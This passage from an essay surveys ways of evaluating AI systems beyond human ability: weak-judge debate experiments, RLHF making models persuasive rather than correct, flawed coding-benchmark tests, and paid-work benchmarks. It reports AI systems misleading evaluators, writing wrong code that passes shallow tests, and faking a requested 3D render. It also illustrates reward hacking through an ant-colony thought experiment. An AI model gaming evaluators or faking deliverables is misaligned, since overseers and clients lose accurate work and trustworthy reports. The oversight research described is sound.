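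The judges' task was easier than judging a superhuman system would be, for two reasons. The debaters had information the judges lacked, but they were not necessarily better at reasoning. The judges could also rely on the marked quotations. Without them, a debater could have invented a different story in which its answer was correct, and the judge could not have found out.

### Judges who lack ability

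*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) reports debates on nine sets of questions. In three sets, the debaters had a text that the judge could not see, as in the story experiment. In the other six, which included mathematics, logic and science, the judge saw everything the debaters saw, so its only possible disadvantage was being less able to use that information. Gemini Pro 1.5 argued both sides, and four models of different strengths judged.

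When the judges could not see the text, all of them except the weakest, Gemma 7B, did better with debate than when they answered alone. All the judges did best when they read the text themselves. Most of the benefit of debate disappeared when nothing was hidden from the judge. On text-only questions where the judge could see everything, GPT-3.5 improved slightly with debate, and Gemini Pro 1.0's improvement was small enough to be chance. Gemma 7B did better without debate, perhaps because it was too weak to learn much from the arguments. Gemini Pro 1.5 also did worse when it judged debates between copies of itself than when it answered alone. It was already as capable as the debaters, so it had little to gain from them.

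The same experiments show why a judge's overall accuracy can be misleading. In one version, a single adviser chose which answer to defend, as a real system would. Judges believed it about as often when it was wrong as when it was right. On the questions with a hidden text, the adviser chose correctly 88% of the time, so a judge who always believed it would have scored 88% without catching any mistakes. Adding an opponent made judges much better at noticing when the adviser was wrong, but they also rejected more of its right answers.

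In the more recent *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a wider gap in ability between advisers and judges. They collected 620 expert-level questions on which two strong models had given different answers, one of them correct. The judges were two much weaker models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B. Besides debate, they tried a method called disagreement resolution, in which the two strong models look for the exact point where their arguments diverge and may adopt each other's answers.

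| How the judge decided | Correct on average |
|---|---|
| Without help | 19.6% |
| After a debate | 49.2% |
| After reading two independent arguments | 57.0% |
| After disagreement resolution | 62.1% |
| By always following the more accurate adviser | 64.6% |

Debate was no better than choosing between the two advisers by coin toss. Disagreement resolution did better, but the judge contributed very little. The advisers eventually agreed on at least 96% of the questions, and GPT-4o-mini, as judge, accepted their agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases. The accuracy of the verdict therefore depended almost entirely on whether the advisers let correct arguments change their minds. When GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 discussed questions from Humanity's Last Exam, they often settled on the wrong answer. The judges were right less than 40% of the time, compared with about 57% when they read the same two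 advisers' independent arguments. Disagreement resolution also assumes that the advisers are honest.

The last row of the table is Goldman's track record in its simplest form. In both pairs, one adviser was right more often than the other, and a judge who knew which one could have followed that adviser without reading any arguments. Doing so would have beaten every other method on average, although disagreement resolution did slightly better with one of the pairs (67.6% against 64.9%). Compiling that record, however, requires questions with known answers.

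### How the capability gap affects success

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) treat judging as a contest between a judge and a debater. They give each model one Elo rating as a judge and another as a debater, then estimate the judge's chance of success from the difference between the judge's rating and the debater's, using the same formula as in chess.

Each rating, E, depends in turn on the model's general ability, g. For g, the researchers used scores from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. They assume that the relationship has three parts:

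- E = E₁ if g is below g₁
- E = E₁ + α(g − g₁) if g is between g₁ and g₂
- E = E₂ if g is above g₂

Below g₁, a model is too weak to play at all, so small improvements in general ability make no difference. Between g₁ and g₂, each extra point of general ability adds α points of skill at the task. Above g₂, further general ability adds no skill, as in noughts and crosses once a player knows how to force a draw.

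On TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, α was positive for judges and close to zero for debaters. Better models were better judges, but they were no better at misleading a judge when an equally able opponent argued the other side. Taken literally, this means that the outcome depends on the judge's ability rather than on the size of the gap between judge and debaters. Two other sets of questions gave similar results, while a fourth showed little effect of ability for either judges or debaters.

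A judge far weaker than today's best models would still do badly. With a gap of 400 points, which means that people prefer the stronger model's answers about ten to one, Engels and colleagues estimate a success rate of 51.7%, compared with 50% for guessing. The estimate allows for help from intermediate models, where a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. This makes each gap smaller, but every check has to succeed. Four independent checks that each succeed 90% of the time will all succeed only 66% of the time. The estimate extends straight lines fitted to a limited set of models, so the exact figure deserves little weight.

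Suppose we used debate to measure intelligence by asking two-choice questions and giving a system a point whenever the judge sided with its answer. If the judge picks the right answer 88% of the time, as Khan's human judges did, a perfect system scores 88%. A system that is right 80% of the time scores 0.8 × 0.88 + 0.2 × 0.12, or 72.8%, and about 50 questions are enough to make the difference between the two scores twice its standard error. If the judge is right only 51.7% of the time, the two systems score 51.7% and 51.0%. The better system still scores higher, but we would need about 43,000 questions to show it with the same confidence.

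This calculation assumes that the judge is equally likely to accept a wrong answer from either system. That may not be true if one of them has had more practice at convincing judges.

### Training a system to win approval

Developers train many chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People rate or compare a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the training makes highly rated kinds of output more common. The method rewards outputs that look right to the raters, whether or not they are right.

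A simple formula shows how that can go wrong. If a model is right with probability c, and people approve a share *a* of its right answers and a share *f* of its wrong ones, its approval rate is

ca + (1 − c)f

Suppose a model is right half the time, and people approve 80% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. Its approval rate is 60%. If training makes the wrong answers more convincing, so that people approve 65% of them, the approval rate rises to 72.5%. It would rise by the same amount if the wrong answers became no more convincing but the model were right about 81% of the time. Someone who saw only the approval rate couldn't tell which had happened. On a hard task, learning to sound right may also be much easier than learning to be right, so we should expect the model to learn that first.

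*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reported this effect in an experiment with human evaluators. The model answered two-choice questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and in a second task it wrote short programs. The evaluators could consult the passage but had only three minutes per question, or ten minutes per program. They did not know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

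After RLHF, people approved the outputs more often, by 6 to 14 percentage points, but correctness barely changed. They approved 65.1% of wrong answers to the reading questions, up from 41.0%, and 47.9% of wrong programs, up from 29.6%. In a second version of the reading experiment, which used a different reward, the share of wrong answers they approved rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF than on the earlier ones, so they had not become careless.

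The programs show how a model can learn this without anyone intending it. In a pilot study, people usually tested a program with two or three simple inputs, so the researchers rewarded the model if its program passed the two simplest tests available. The trained model wrote wrong programs that passed all the tests the evaluators thought of. Its code was also harder to read, so the evaluators had to rely more on those tests. One of its programs passed 26.8% of the full set of tests, while the earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%. But the evaluators easily saw the mistake in the earlier program and missed those in the new one.

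ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* identifies serious flaws in the experiment. In the reading task, the model that gave the rewards was not given the passage, so it could not reward answers for being correct. The model in training was given so little of the passage that about 87% of the questions were impossible to answer from it. It could therefore learn to give convincing answers but could hardly learn to give correct ones. The critics repeated one version of the training with a newer model and gave both models the full text. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and they no longer found the model gaining reward while becoming less accurate.

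The critics did not repeat the study with human evaluators, and they examined the programming task only briefly. In that task, about a third of the problem descriptions were cut short, and a tight length limit may have encouraged dense code. The critics don't dispute the general danger, which they say has already appeared in systems trained on user feedback. They argue that Wen's figures probably exaggerate how often ordinary training on annotators' ratings has this effect. Wen and colleagues replied that they limited the information by design, because real evaluators often can't check long texts either.

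The flaw made the experiment more like judging a superhuman system in one respect, because a reward model that hasn't seen the story resembles a human evaluator who can't tell whether an advanced answer is right. But a superhuman system would be able to determine the right answer, while the model in the experiment mostly could not. If evaluators can recognise even some right answers, a superhuman system might earn more approval by being right than by being persuasive, as the critics' model seems to have done.

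Measures based on approval can therefore fail in a different way from answer keys, which can take marks away from a system that has improved. An evaluator who can be persuaded may give extra marks to a system that has not improved. A much stronger system would probably score well, but we could not tell from its score how much of it came from good answers.

### Questions on which experts disagree

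All the experiments so far used questions with known answers, but much of the work people now give to AI has no known answer. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, note that AI writes at least 75% of the new code at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They know of no documented case in which a leading AI company has used a method such as debate to supervise its production work. They expect AI to produce far more than humans can review well before it produces anything an expert can't understand.

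Bodkin and colleagues propose testing the reviewers. An independent auditor would pick a piece of work and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. If they could not, the work would stop until they could. This should discourage people from approving things they haven't understood. But the audit would also stop excellent work by a system if nobody could explain it.

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) examine companies' hopes of automating research on whether AI systems are safe. They distinguish crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, from fuzzy tasks, where there are no clear criteria for success and reasonable experts may disagree. Fuzzy tasks vary in how hard they are to judge. Most people can recognise a bus in a photograph without being able to define one, but even specialists find it hard to decide what an experiment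 on one AI model implies about the next.

On hard questions, human judgement can be wrong in a consistent direction. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, although they had no good evidence for it. A vote among experts would have confirmed the mistake. Later experiments corrected it, and most sciences can count on such corrections. Bowkis and colleagues argue that safety research can't, because people might discover a wrong verdict only after releasing a dangerous system. They also expect training on human approval to leave mainly the errors that reviewers don't notice, even if the AI isn't trying to deceive anyone.

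One possible remedy is to split a hard question into parts that people can judge. It is easier to judge whether a medicine clashes with the bus driver's other tablets than whether it suits her. But mistakes add up. If an argument has 20 steps and the judge is right about each step 95% of the time, independently of the others, the chance of being right about all 20 is only 36%.

Debate can avoid this problem if the opponent points to the one step it considers false. The judge then has to assess only that step and keeps a 95% chance of being right. This works only if the opponent finds the real mistake and a single step can settle the question, as in a mathematical proof, where one false step invalidates the whole proof.

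Splitting the question of whether an AI system is safe into parts may not resolve a disagreement about it. Someone usually has to decide how relevant each experiment is, and people may disagree about the parts as much as they disagreed about the whole. Splitting still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but Bowkis and colleagues say that nobody knows how often this is true in safety research.

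A judge can be right about each part of an argument and still reach the wrong conclusion. Suppose ten studies find no danger in a system, and each would miss a real danger 30% of the time. If the studies are independent, the chance that all ten would miss it is 0.3¹⁰, or about six in a million. But if they all rely on the same theory of how the system works, and there is a 5% chance that a flaw in the theory would make them all miss the danger, the chance is at least 5%, more than 8,000 times higher. A judge who assessed each study's reliability perfectly could still make the mistake of treating the studies as independent, as with the three experts who agree because two of them copied the first.

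Bowkis and colleagues say that existing methods for splitting up questions have no satisfactory way to recombine such connected pieces of evidence. They suggest testing new methods on questions that specialists can judge but lay people can't, or on finished research projects whose results the AI has not seen. Researchers would then know the right verdicts and could measure whether splitting a question brought the lay judges' verdicts closer to the right ones.

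## Paid work as a test of usefulness

Clients often buy work they could not have done themselves, and they usually know better than anyone what they want it for. Someone who orders a logo only has to decide whether to pay for it, whereas a reviewer of safety research has to decide whether an argument is sound. Some recent benchmarks therefore test whether a client or an employer would accept an AI system's work.

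### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti et al., 2025) tested AI agents on 240 projects that human professionals had already completed. Most came from freelancers on Upwork, a website where clients hire people for remote work. Each project includes a brief, any files the work needs, and the professional's finished version. One project was a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different cut of stone, and another was a one-minute animated advertisement for a tree-care company. Half the projects took the professional more than 11.5 hours. The median price was $200, and the highest was over $10,000.

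An agent receives the brief and the files and produces its own version. Three evaluators then compare it with the professional's, and each chooses one of these verdicts:

1. It is worse, and a reasonable client would not accept it as the commissioned work.
2. It meets the brief as well as the professional's version does, and a reasonable client would accept it.
3. A reasonable client would accept it, and its overall quality is higher than the professional's.

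The *automation rate* is the percentage of projects that get verdict 2 or 3 by majority vote. The researchers first tried grading with detailed checklists, but some work, especially in design, met the listed requirements and still fell short of professional standards. Similarly, the bus driver's tablets met both of her conditions but made her dizzy.

In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%, or six of 240 projects. Many agents submitted corrupted or unfinished files, including an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes. By July 2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported a rate of 41.3% for the model of that name, or about 99 projects, compared with about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6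 Astra.

Better models explain only part of the increase, because the agents also had better working conditions. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* reports that the original tests allowed $30 of computing per project. In July the limit was $50, or $150 for Fable 5. Each agent had up to 24 hours and a computer with more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent criticised its work until the work was good enough or the budget ran out.

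### Who plays the client

The evaluators are trained workers and subject experts who imagine what a reasonable client would do. No client pays for the agent's work or has to use it. Evaluators took 11.4 minutes on average to decide whether to accept a piece of work. A client who refitted a bathroom from one of the floor plans might discover mistakes that nobody could find in that time.

Evaluators agreed with each other 94.4% of the time, but almost all the work was unacceptable, so they would have agreed on most of it by chance. Two evaluators who each accepted a random 3% of the work would agree 94.2% of the time (0.97² + 0.03²). The real evaluators surely did better than chance, since anyone can tell that a file won't open, but the 94.4% figure doesn't show how well they would agree about good work. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as the agents' work becomes more complex.

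The Center for AI Safety also tried to automate the evaluation. Its judge was an AI agent that opened both versions in real software and decided whether a client would accept the one made by the agent being tested. The researchers adjusted the judge's threshold until it accepted roughly 3% of four earlier models' work, about as much as people did. With two newer models, the judge accepted more work than people had, 17.9% versus 6.25% for GPT-5.5 and 18.8% versus 8.33% for Opus 4.8. It still ranked the models in almost the same order as people did, with a correlation of 0.90.

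In one of GPT-5.5's projects, a client wanted a realistic picture of a redesigned bathroom, based on a 3D model. GPT-5.5 built a crude model, then used an image generator to make an attractive picture that did not show the model. An evaluator could catch this only by opening the model and inspecting its geometry, and current AI agents are poor at operating 3D software. The AI evaluator lacked the same skill as the agent it was judging. A person who could use the software would have caught the fake, even without being able to design a bathroom.

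### Experts who compare work without knowing who did it

OpenAI's benchmark *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including nursing, law and engineering. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote them. For 220 of the tasks, other professionals in the same occupation compared a model's work with a human expert's without knowing which was which. Each comparison took more than an hour on average.

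The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons. OpenAI later reported 83.0% for GPT-5.4, which it released in March 2026. In autumn 2025, the best models were close to experts on GDPval, while the best agent completed one project in forty on the Remote Labor Index. The results differ partly because the tasks differ: GDPval has many documents and spreadsheets, while the index has many videos, 3D models and architectural plans.

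GDPval's instructions also contain the full context of each task. When the researchers left some of it out, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out what was missing, which an employee has to do every day. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that six models attempted real tasks from the research group Epoch AI and none met the group's standard for an employee.

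GDPval's graders disagreed with each other much more than the index's evaluators did. A grader's verdict counts as 1 if the model's work is better, 0 if the human's is better and 0.5 for a tie. The agreement between two graders who give verdicts H₁ and H₂ is

1 − |H₁ − H₂|

averaged over all pairs. It came to 71%. Two graders who never declared a tie and chose at random would score 50%. If we ignore ties and assume that each grader makes independent mistakes about which version is really better, 71% agreement means that each is right about 82% of the time. A model whose work was better in every comparison would then win only 82% of them, unless its advantage was easier to see than the differences between the versions in the study.

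Some of the disagreement may be about what matters rather than about facts. Claude Opus 4.1 did especially well on appearance, such as the layout of slides, while GPT-5 did especially well on accuracy. A grader preparing for a sales meeting and one preparing for an audit could choose differently without either being mistaken. The comparisons were also not perfectly blind, because Grok sometimes referred to itself by name.

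Patwardhan and colleagues found that graders agreed most often about the weakest models, whose work was easier to tell from an expert's. Chance explains part of this. If graders prefer the human's work 90% of the time, they will agree by chance in at least 82% of cases, compared with only 50% if they prefer it half the time. Graders agree least when a model's work is close in quality to the experts'.

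### Would a maintainer accept the code?

Code seems to need less judgement to evaluate than a logo, because programmers can run it. SWE-bench Verified, long a standard test of AI programming, uses 500 real problems from open-source projects. A model writes a change to the code, and the benchmark runs the project's tests on it. Programmers checked the problems and their tests in advance, which is why the name includes "Verified".

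Many of the tests were still wrong. In February 2026, OpenAI reported an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. It found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that rejected working solutions. In some cases the test called a function by a name that appeared in the original programmer's solution but not in the problem description, so a model could fix the fault and still fail because it chose another name.

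These 82 or so problems make up about 16% of the benchmark. If their tests rejected every solution but the original, a flawless programmer who had never seen the original solutions would score about 84%. A model that had memorised those solutions could score higher, as could a model that had memorised an exam key with errors in it. OpenAI found that models had seen some of the problems in training.

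The tests also make the opposite mistake. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts or "merges", reviewed 296 AI-written changes to three of the benchmark's projects. They would have rejected many that passed the tests. A maintainer could object that a change didn't solve the problem, broke something else or was poorly written. Code quality matters to maintainers because they often have to change the code later, and poor code is harder to change even if it works now.

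The company Cognition built a benchmark, FrontierCode, around the maintainer's decision. According to Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*, more than 20 maintainers wrote tasks from their own projects and spent over 40 hours on each. Version 1.1 scores a change using tests the model cannot see and criteria the maintainer writes, such as keeping to the project's conventions and not breaking existing features, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*. In Anthropic's comparison on FrontierCode 2.0, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5%.

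Written criteria let developers test a new model without asking the maintainer again, but the criteria also turn the maintainer's judgement into a specification. If a model found a much simpler design that made one of the criteria pointless, the design might lose points on the benchmark even though a maintainer who read the code might be delighted with it.

### No extra credit for exceeding a professional

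The automation rate has a ceiling even if the evaluators never make a mistake. Suppose systems X and Y both charge $20 per project. X just matches the professional on every project in the Remote Labor Index, while Y produces work that any client would prefer by a wide margin.

| Measure | System X | System Y |
|---|---|---|
| Automation rate | 100% | 100% |
| Dollars earned | $143,991 | $143,991 |
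| Fall in the cost of all projects | about 97% | about 97% |

The evaluators record that Y's work is better by giving it verdict 3 instead of 2, but the automation rate counts the two verdicts equally. "Dollars earned" adds up what the professionals charged for the projects a system completes, so it gives more weight to expensive projects. This is informative about weak systems. Manus, for example, completed 2.5% of the projects but earned only 1.2% of the money, so it mostly completed cheaper ones. But dollars earned doesn't reward work that is better than adequate either, since a brilliant logo earns the same $200 as an adequate one.

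The last measure, which Mazeika and colleagues call "autoflation", is the fall in the cost of the whole set of projects when a buyer uses the cheapest acceptable way of completing each:

1 − Σ min(human's cost, cheapest AI's cost) / Σ human's cost

If an AI system fails a project, its price for that project counts as infinite, so the buyer hires the human. If humans charge $200 for one project and $1,000 for another, and an AI system can do only the first, for $20, the total cost falls from $1,200 to $1,020, an autoflation of 15%. Autoflation can differ between two systems that complete every project if one is cheaper, but it doesn't measure quality beyond what the client would accept.

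Relative measures avoid this ceiling. The index also has an Elo rating, for which evaluators compare two agents' versions side by side and choose the better one. The human professionals' rating is fixed at 1,000, and a system can exceed it. In 2025 Manus had the highest AI rating, 509. Patwardhan and colleagues likewise say that GDPval has no upper limit, because they could replace the human expert's work with a strong model's as the baseline for comparison.

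This works in chess because the rules decide who won, but here people decide, so the rating can rise only as long as they can tell which version is better. On the index, two evaluators comparing the same pair of AI versions agreed on which was better, or that neither was, only 56.9% of the time, compared with about 33% for guessing. They chose opposite versions in only 5.9% of cases, but clients would have rejected most of the work they were comparing. If two bridge designs are both better than any engineer could produce, an engineer might see no difference between them, even if one would last a century longer.

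### Credence goods

A real sale doesn't prove that a product is useful, even though a buyer who pays has more at stake than an evaluator who imagines paying. Michael Darby and Edi Karni pointed out in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973) that some qualities of a product remain hidden even after the buyer has used it. A shopper can judge the colour of a shirt in the shop and the taste of tinned fish at dinner, but a patient whose surgeon has removed a healthy appendix feels the same afterwards as one whose appendix was diseased. Economists now call such products *credence goods* because the buyer has to take the seller's word for their quality.

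In a field experiment described in *Health Services as Credence Goods* (2020), Felix Gottschalk, Wanda Mimra and Christian Waibel measured how often sellers exploit this. They sent a patient who needed no treatment to 180 dentists in Switzerland, and 28% of the dentists recommended treatment anyway. Dentists with shorter waiting times, who presumably had more free appointments, were more likely to do so.

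A patient who accepted an unnecessary filling would pay for it and might well go back to the same dentist. If we measured dentists by their income, those who sold the filling would rank above those who correctly sent the patient home. The researchers could identify the bad advice only because they already knew from a competent dentist that the patient's teeth were sound.

Buyers can partly protect themselves. If each dentist independently has a 28% chance of recommending needless treatment, two dentists will both do so only about 8% of the time. A patient could also pay one dentist for the diagnosis and another for the treatment, so that the first has nothing to gain from finding a cavity. With an AI system that knew more than any dentist, separating diagnosis from treatment would still remove the motive to oversell, but a human second opinion could not confirm a diagnosis that no human could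 make.

The Remote Labor Index mostly avoids credence goods, which are goods whose quality buyers can't judge even after receiving them. It leaves out back-end programming and work that evaluators would have to wait to judge, such as improving a website's position in search results. This makes the evaluators' judgments more reliable, but it also excludes much of the work where acceptance is the weakest evidence of usefulness. For example, a shopkeeper can see that a new website takes orders but can't tell whether it leaks customers' card numbers.

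### Using outcomes as the judge

If nobody can judge the work, we could measure its effects. The cancer that no radiologist can see is a good test of this. Suppose radiologists examine 10,000 scans and find cancer in 50 patients. System A flags the same 50 patients. System B flags those 50 and 20 more, and within a year 15 of the 20 develop a cancer that doctors can diagnose.

| | System A | System B |
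|---|---|---|
| Patients flagged | 50 | 70 |
| Correct by the radiologists' labels | 50 (100%) | 50 (71%) |
| Correct after a year | 50 (100%) | 65 (93%) |
| Cancers missed, after a year | 15 | 0 |

On the day of the scans, B seems like a less accurate version of A. After a year we know that A missed 15 of 65 cancers, a far more serious fault than B's five false alarms. But Manheim doubts that anyone would check.

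Waiting for results is bad for the patients and also makes the measurements out of date. Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index less than five months after Fable 5 scored 15.8%, so a developer who waited a year for each result would be measuring systems it had already replaced.

Doctors may also struggle to tell what caused the outcome. Suppose they believe B, treat all 20 patients early, and none of them falls ill. The record would look the same if B had been wrong about all 20 and the treatment had been pointless. To find out, the doctors could treat a random half of the patients B flags and monitor the rest. If 75% of the untreated patients developed cancer and 10% of the treated ones did, then most of B's warnings were right and the treatment worked. Such a trial is easiest to justify while doctors still doubt the system, because not treating those patients is then normal care.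 Once they trust it, they would be withholding treatment from people they believe to be ill.

Accident rates are a better case, because people can count crashes without understanding how a car drives. Manheim says that self-driving cars already have fewer accidents than human drivers, but doubts that we could tell a slightly superhuman car from a far better one. For example, suppose people have one serious crash per million miles, car A is ten times safer and car B is a hundred times safer. Over 10 million miles, we would expect ten crashes from people, one from A and 0.1 from B. The chance of having no crashes at all would be about 37% for A and 90% for B. Telling them apart reliably would take perhaps ten times as many miles, and more as the cars get safer.

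The conditions in which a system is used also limit what paid work can measure. Self-driving cars keep to the speed limit, so their record doesn't show whether they could drive safely at twice that speed. Any measure that counts failures also has a ceiling, because a system can't have fewer than zero accidents.

Profit has no such ceiling, since a business can always earn more. But it depends heavily on luck. If 1,000 traders each had an even chance of beating the market every year, we should expect about one to do it ten years running. Profit also includes money gained by deceiving others, and leaves out benefits that a business gives away, such as OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof, which anyone can use for free. Testing whether a business survives would just set another pass mark, because a firm that barely covers its costs would pass along with one that transforms its industry.

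### Whether prices can measure intelligence

Profit needs prices, and so does Robin Hanson's proposal to describe a system by its production function. Hanson was objecting to a cruder idea of the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had suggested dividing a system's optimisation power (roughly, how hard its results are to reach by chance) by the resources it uses. A simple production function illustrates Hanson's point. Suppose a system that uses C units of computing produces

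Y = 10√C

units of output. With one unit of computing it produces 10, and with four units it produces 20. Output per unit of computing falls from 10 to 5, although it is the same system and no less intelligent. Hanson would look at the whole function and at its partial derivatives, which give the extra output from a little more of one input.

In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008), Yudkowsky admits that dividing by total resources is crude, but replies that a partial derivative also divides output by resources, just in smaller amounts. A measure of intelligence has to account for resources somehow, or evolution, which has had 3.85 billion years and an enormous number of trials, might seem more intelligent than a human engineer.

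The more serious difficulty is the unit of output. A factory can count identical bolts, but two copies of the same file are worth about as much as one, so every useful piece of information is different from the rest. Economists compare unlike things by their market prices, but this makes the market another evaluator. Yudkowsky objects that it "palms off the problem of valuation on hedge funds", and that a society whose hedge funds are stupid will have stupid prices.

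The market is a very good evaluator because prices combine what millions of people know, and anyone who notices a mistake can profit by correcting it. We can therefore use prices to evaluate systems up to roughly the combined ability of all the traders. A superhuman system could raise this limit by trading, since its purchases would push prices towards its own estimates. But we would then be measuring the system partly against its own estimates.

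Yudkowsky also objects that a more powerful system might value resources very differently than a human economy does, so we can't use market prices to measure how intelligent the economy itself is. We know roughly how pay varies with intelligence among humans, but this doesn't help much in measuring minds outside the human range. Yudkowsky illustrates the problem by asking how much anyone would pay a chimpanzee to run a hedge fund.

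A capable enough system would also change the prices used to measure it. Suppose a logo costs $200 because it takes a designer half a day, and a system then makes 1,000 equally good logos for $1 each. At the old price, its output is worth $200,000. Competition soon brings the price down to about $1, and the same output is then worth $1,000. If we use current prices, the system's success lowers its score. If we keep the old prices, as "dollars earned" does, our measure is out of date, and we have no old price for anything the system invents.

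Yudkowsky says he may have to settle for a partial ordering, in which one system ranks above another if it performs better with the same resources. Suppose that, with equal resources, system A makes 12 logos and 5 floor plans while system B makes 10 and 4. A's output is worth more whatever the prices are. But if B makes 10 logos and 8 floor plans, the ranking depends on prices. With logos at $200 and floor plans at $300, B's output is worth $4,400 and A's $3,900. If the price of floor plans falls to $100, A's output is worth $2,900 and B's $2,800. A system that made floor plans cheap to produce could itself cause that fall in price.

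## Ants giving instructions to humans: a thought experiment about specifying what is useful

Clients, maintainers and markets judge work that already exists. But anyone who wants useful work from a system, or who sets the scoring rules before a test begins, must say in advance what would count as useful. If the system could do things that nobody has imagined, they will be missing from the instructions.

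We can't give a direct example of an outcome that no human has thought of, because a human would have to think of it to describe it. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer gets around this by having humans take the place of the superintelligent AI and supposing that ants have somehow gained control over what humans do. The humans faithfully do what the ants would want "by the ants' own concepts", which may differ from what humans think is good for ants. Conitzer assumes that the ants can't make themselves more intelligent. He asks whether each arrangement would serve the ants well, not whether it is technically feasible.

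### Seven ways to serve an ant colony

Each arrangement appears as an imagined memoir by one of the humans. In the first, humans build bridges for the ants and spear anteaters, tasks that ants understand. This works well until the ants start dying of a disease. Nobody asked the humans to study anything, so they have no theory of infection, and they carry on with their usual tasks while the colonies collapse.

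In the second memoir, humans may act as they like, and they get satisfaction from killing anteaters near a colony. They therefore breed anteaters on enormous farms, then release and spear them next to the ants. Some ants get eaten. AI researchers call this *reward hacking*, which means earning a reward in a way its designers did not intend. Conitzer points out that people could easily have foreseen the best-known example, an AI that turns everything into paperclips. The ants could not have foreseen the farms, and nobody could explain the farms to them afterwards.

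The ants could prevent such schemes by restricting what humans do, but the restrictions would also prevent a cure. If humans may study the world in their spare time but must keep to their old tasks, they can identify the fungus killing the ants but can't treat it. If they may only share what they learn, they can tell the ants where food is, but no ant can understand infection. If they may act on their own theories, but only in ways an ant would recognise, they can turn an infected ant away from the colony but can't use an antifungal, and many colonies collapse.

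The sixth memoir describes ants who declare a few things sacred and leave everything else to the humans. The humans fill Mars with laboratories, guard against meteorites and plan to move the Earth as the sun ages, all to protect the ants. But the anthill is sacred, so nobody may change it, and the ants can never live anywhere that needs a slightly different one. Conitzer suggests the ants might have liked to spread to other planets.

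In the last memoir, humans try to work out what the ants would want if they understood what humans understand. A Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences decides to send a few ants through space at nearly the speed of light. Time will pass more slowly for them, so they can watch other colonies develop quickly. Conitzer doubts that the council's question has an answer, because an ant that could understand space travel would be a very different creature. If the council instead maximised the ants' pleasure minus their pain, it would be acting on its own view of what is good for ants.

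These failures would also distort a measure of intelligence. Suppose the ants scored each human by counting bridges built and anteaters killed. A human who spent a year developing an antifungal would score nothing for that year, while the anteater farmer would get a record score. The ants cannot fix this by adding "antifungals developed" to the list, because they lack the concept of an antifungal. Conitzer accepts that we might settle for one of these arrangements if we admit what it leaves out.

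### Criteria that change during judging

People often can't specify what they want even when they have all the concepts they need. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) describes a study in which nine people who build products with language models tried to specify what makes an answer good. GPT-3.5 Turbo had picked out up to three well-known people or other entities from each of 100 tweets and described each one in a sentence. The participants had up to 40 minutes to create automatic checks for these answers. A tool suggested criteria, which the participants could edit. They then marked individual answers as good or bad, and the tool chose the checks that best matched their marks.

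Five of the nine wanted to add criteria after seeing new kinds of bad answers, but they would have had to restart the process in the tool. They also reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them at first rejected any answer that listed something other than a proper noun, but after seeing more answers, they wanted to accept those that listed mostly proper nouns. Shankar and colleagues call this *criteria drift*. People need criteria to mark answers, but they only find out what their criteria are by marking.

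All the participants also had a rule against hashtags, but they didn't all mean the same thing by it. When a tweet contained "#Nike", one participant did not want Nike in the answer, while another wanted the name without the symbol. Both got the same check for the symbol, which matched only the second participant's marks. The first participant worked out what the rule should have been only after marking several answers.

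Some of this drift is learning, and some may be the marker lowering the standard to suit the system. Suppose 50 of the 100 answers list only proper nouns and another 30 list mostly proper nouns. If the marker changes the rule from "all" to "most", the model's score rises from 50% to 80%, although its answers are the same. To compare this model with a later one, the marker would have to mark both by the new rule.

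Shankar and colleagues doubt that people's criteria would stop changing if they had more time, because their participants were adapting the criteria to whatever the model produced, much as courts keep refining the law when new kinds of cases arise. Their study was too small and too short to settle the question. A system that kept producing unfamiliar kinds of work would give its evaluators more reason to keep revising their criteria.

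*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) suggests why people can't just list their criteria. Organisms evolved many separate ways of telling good from bad, at different times and for different situations, so most of what we value is implicit. The paper concludes that no *utility function*, a rule that gives every outcome a number, could capture it. That conclusion goes further than the evidence, since values with many sources may still have a mathematical summary. But the paper's account of how values evolved is a good reason to doubt that anyone could write one down by thinking about what they want.

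### Goals that depend on a mistaken picture of the world

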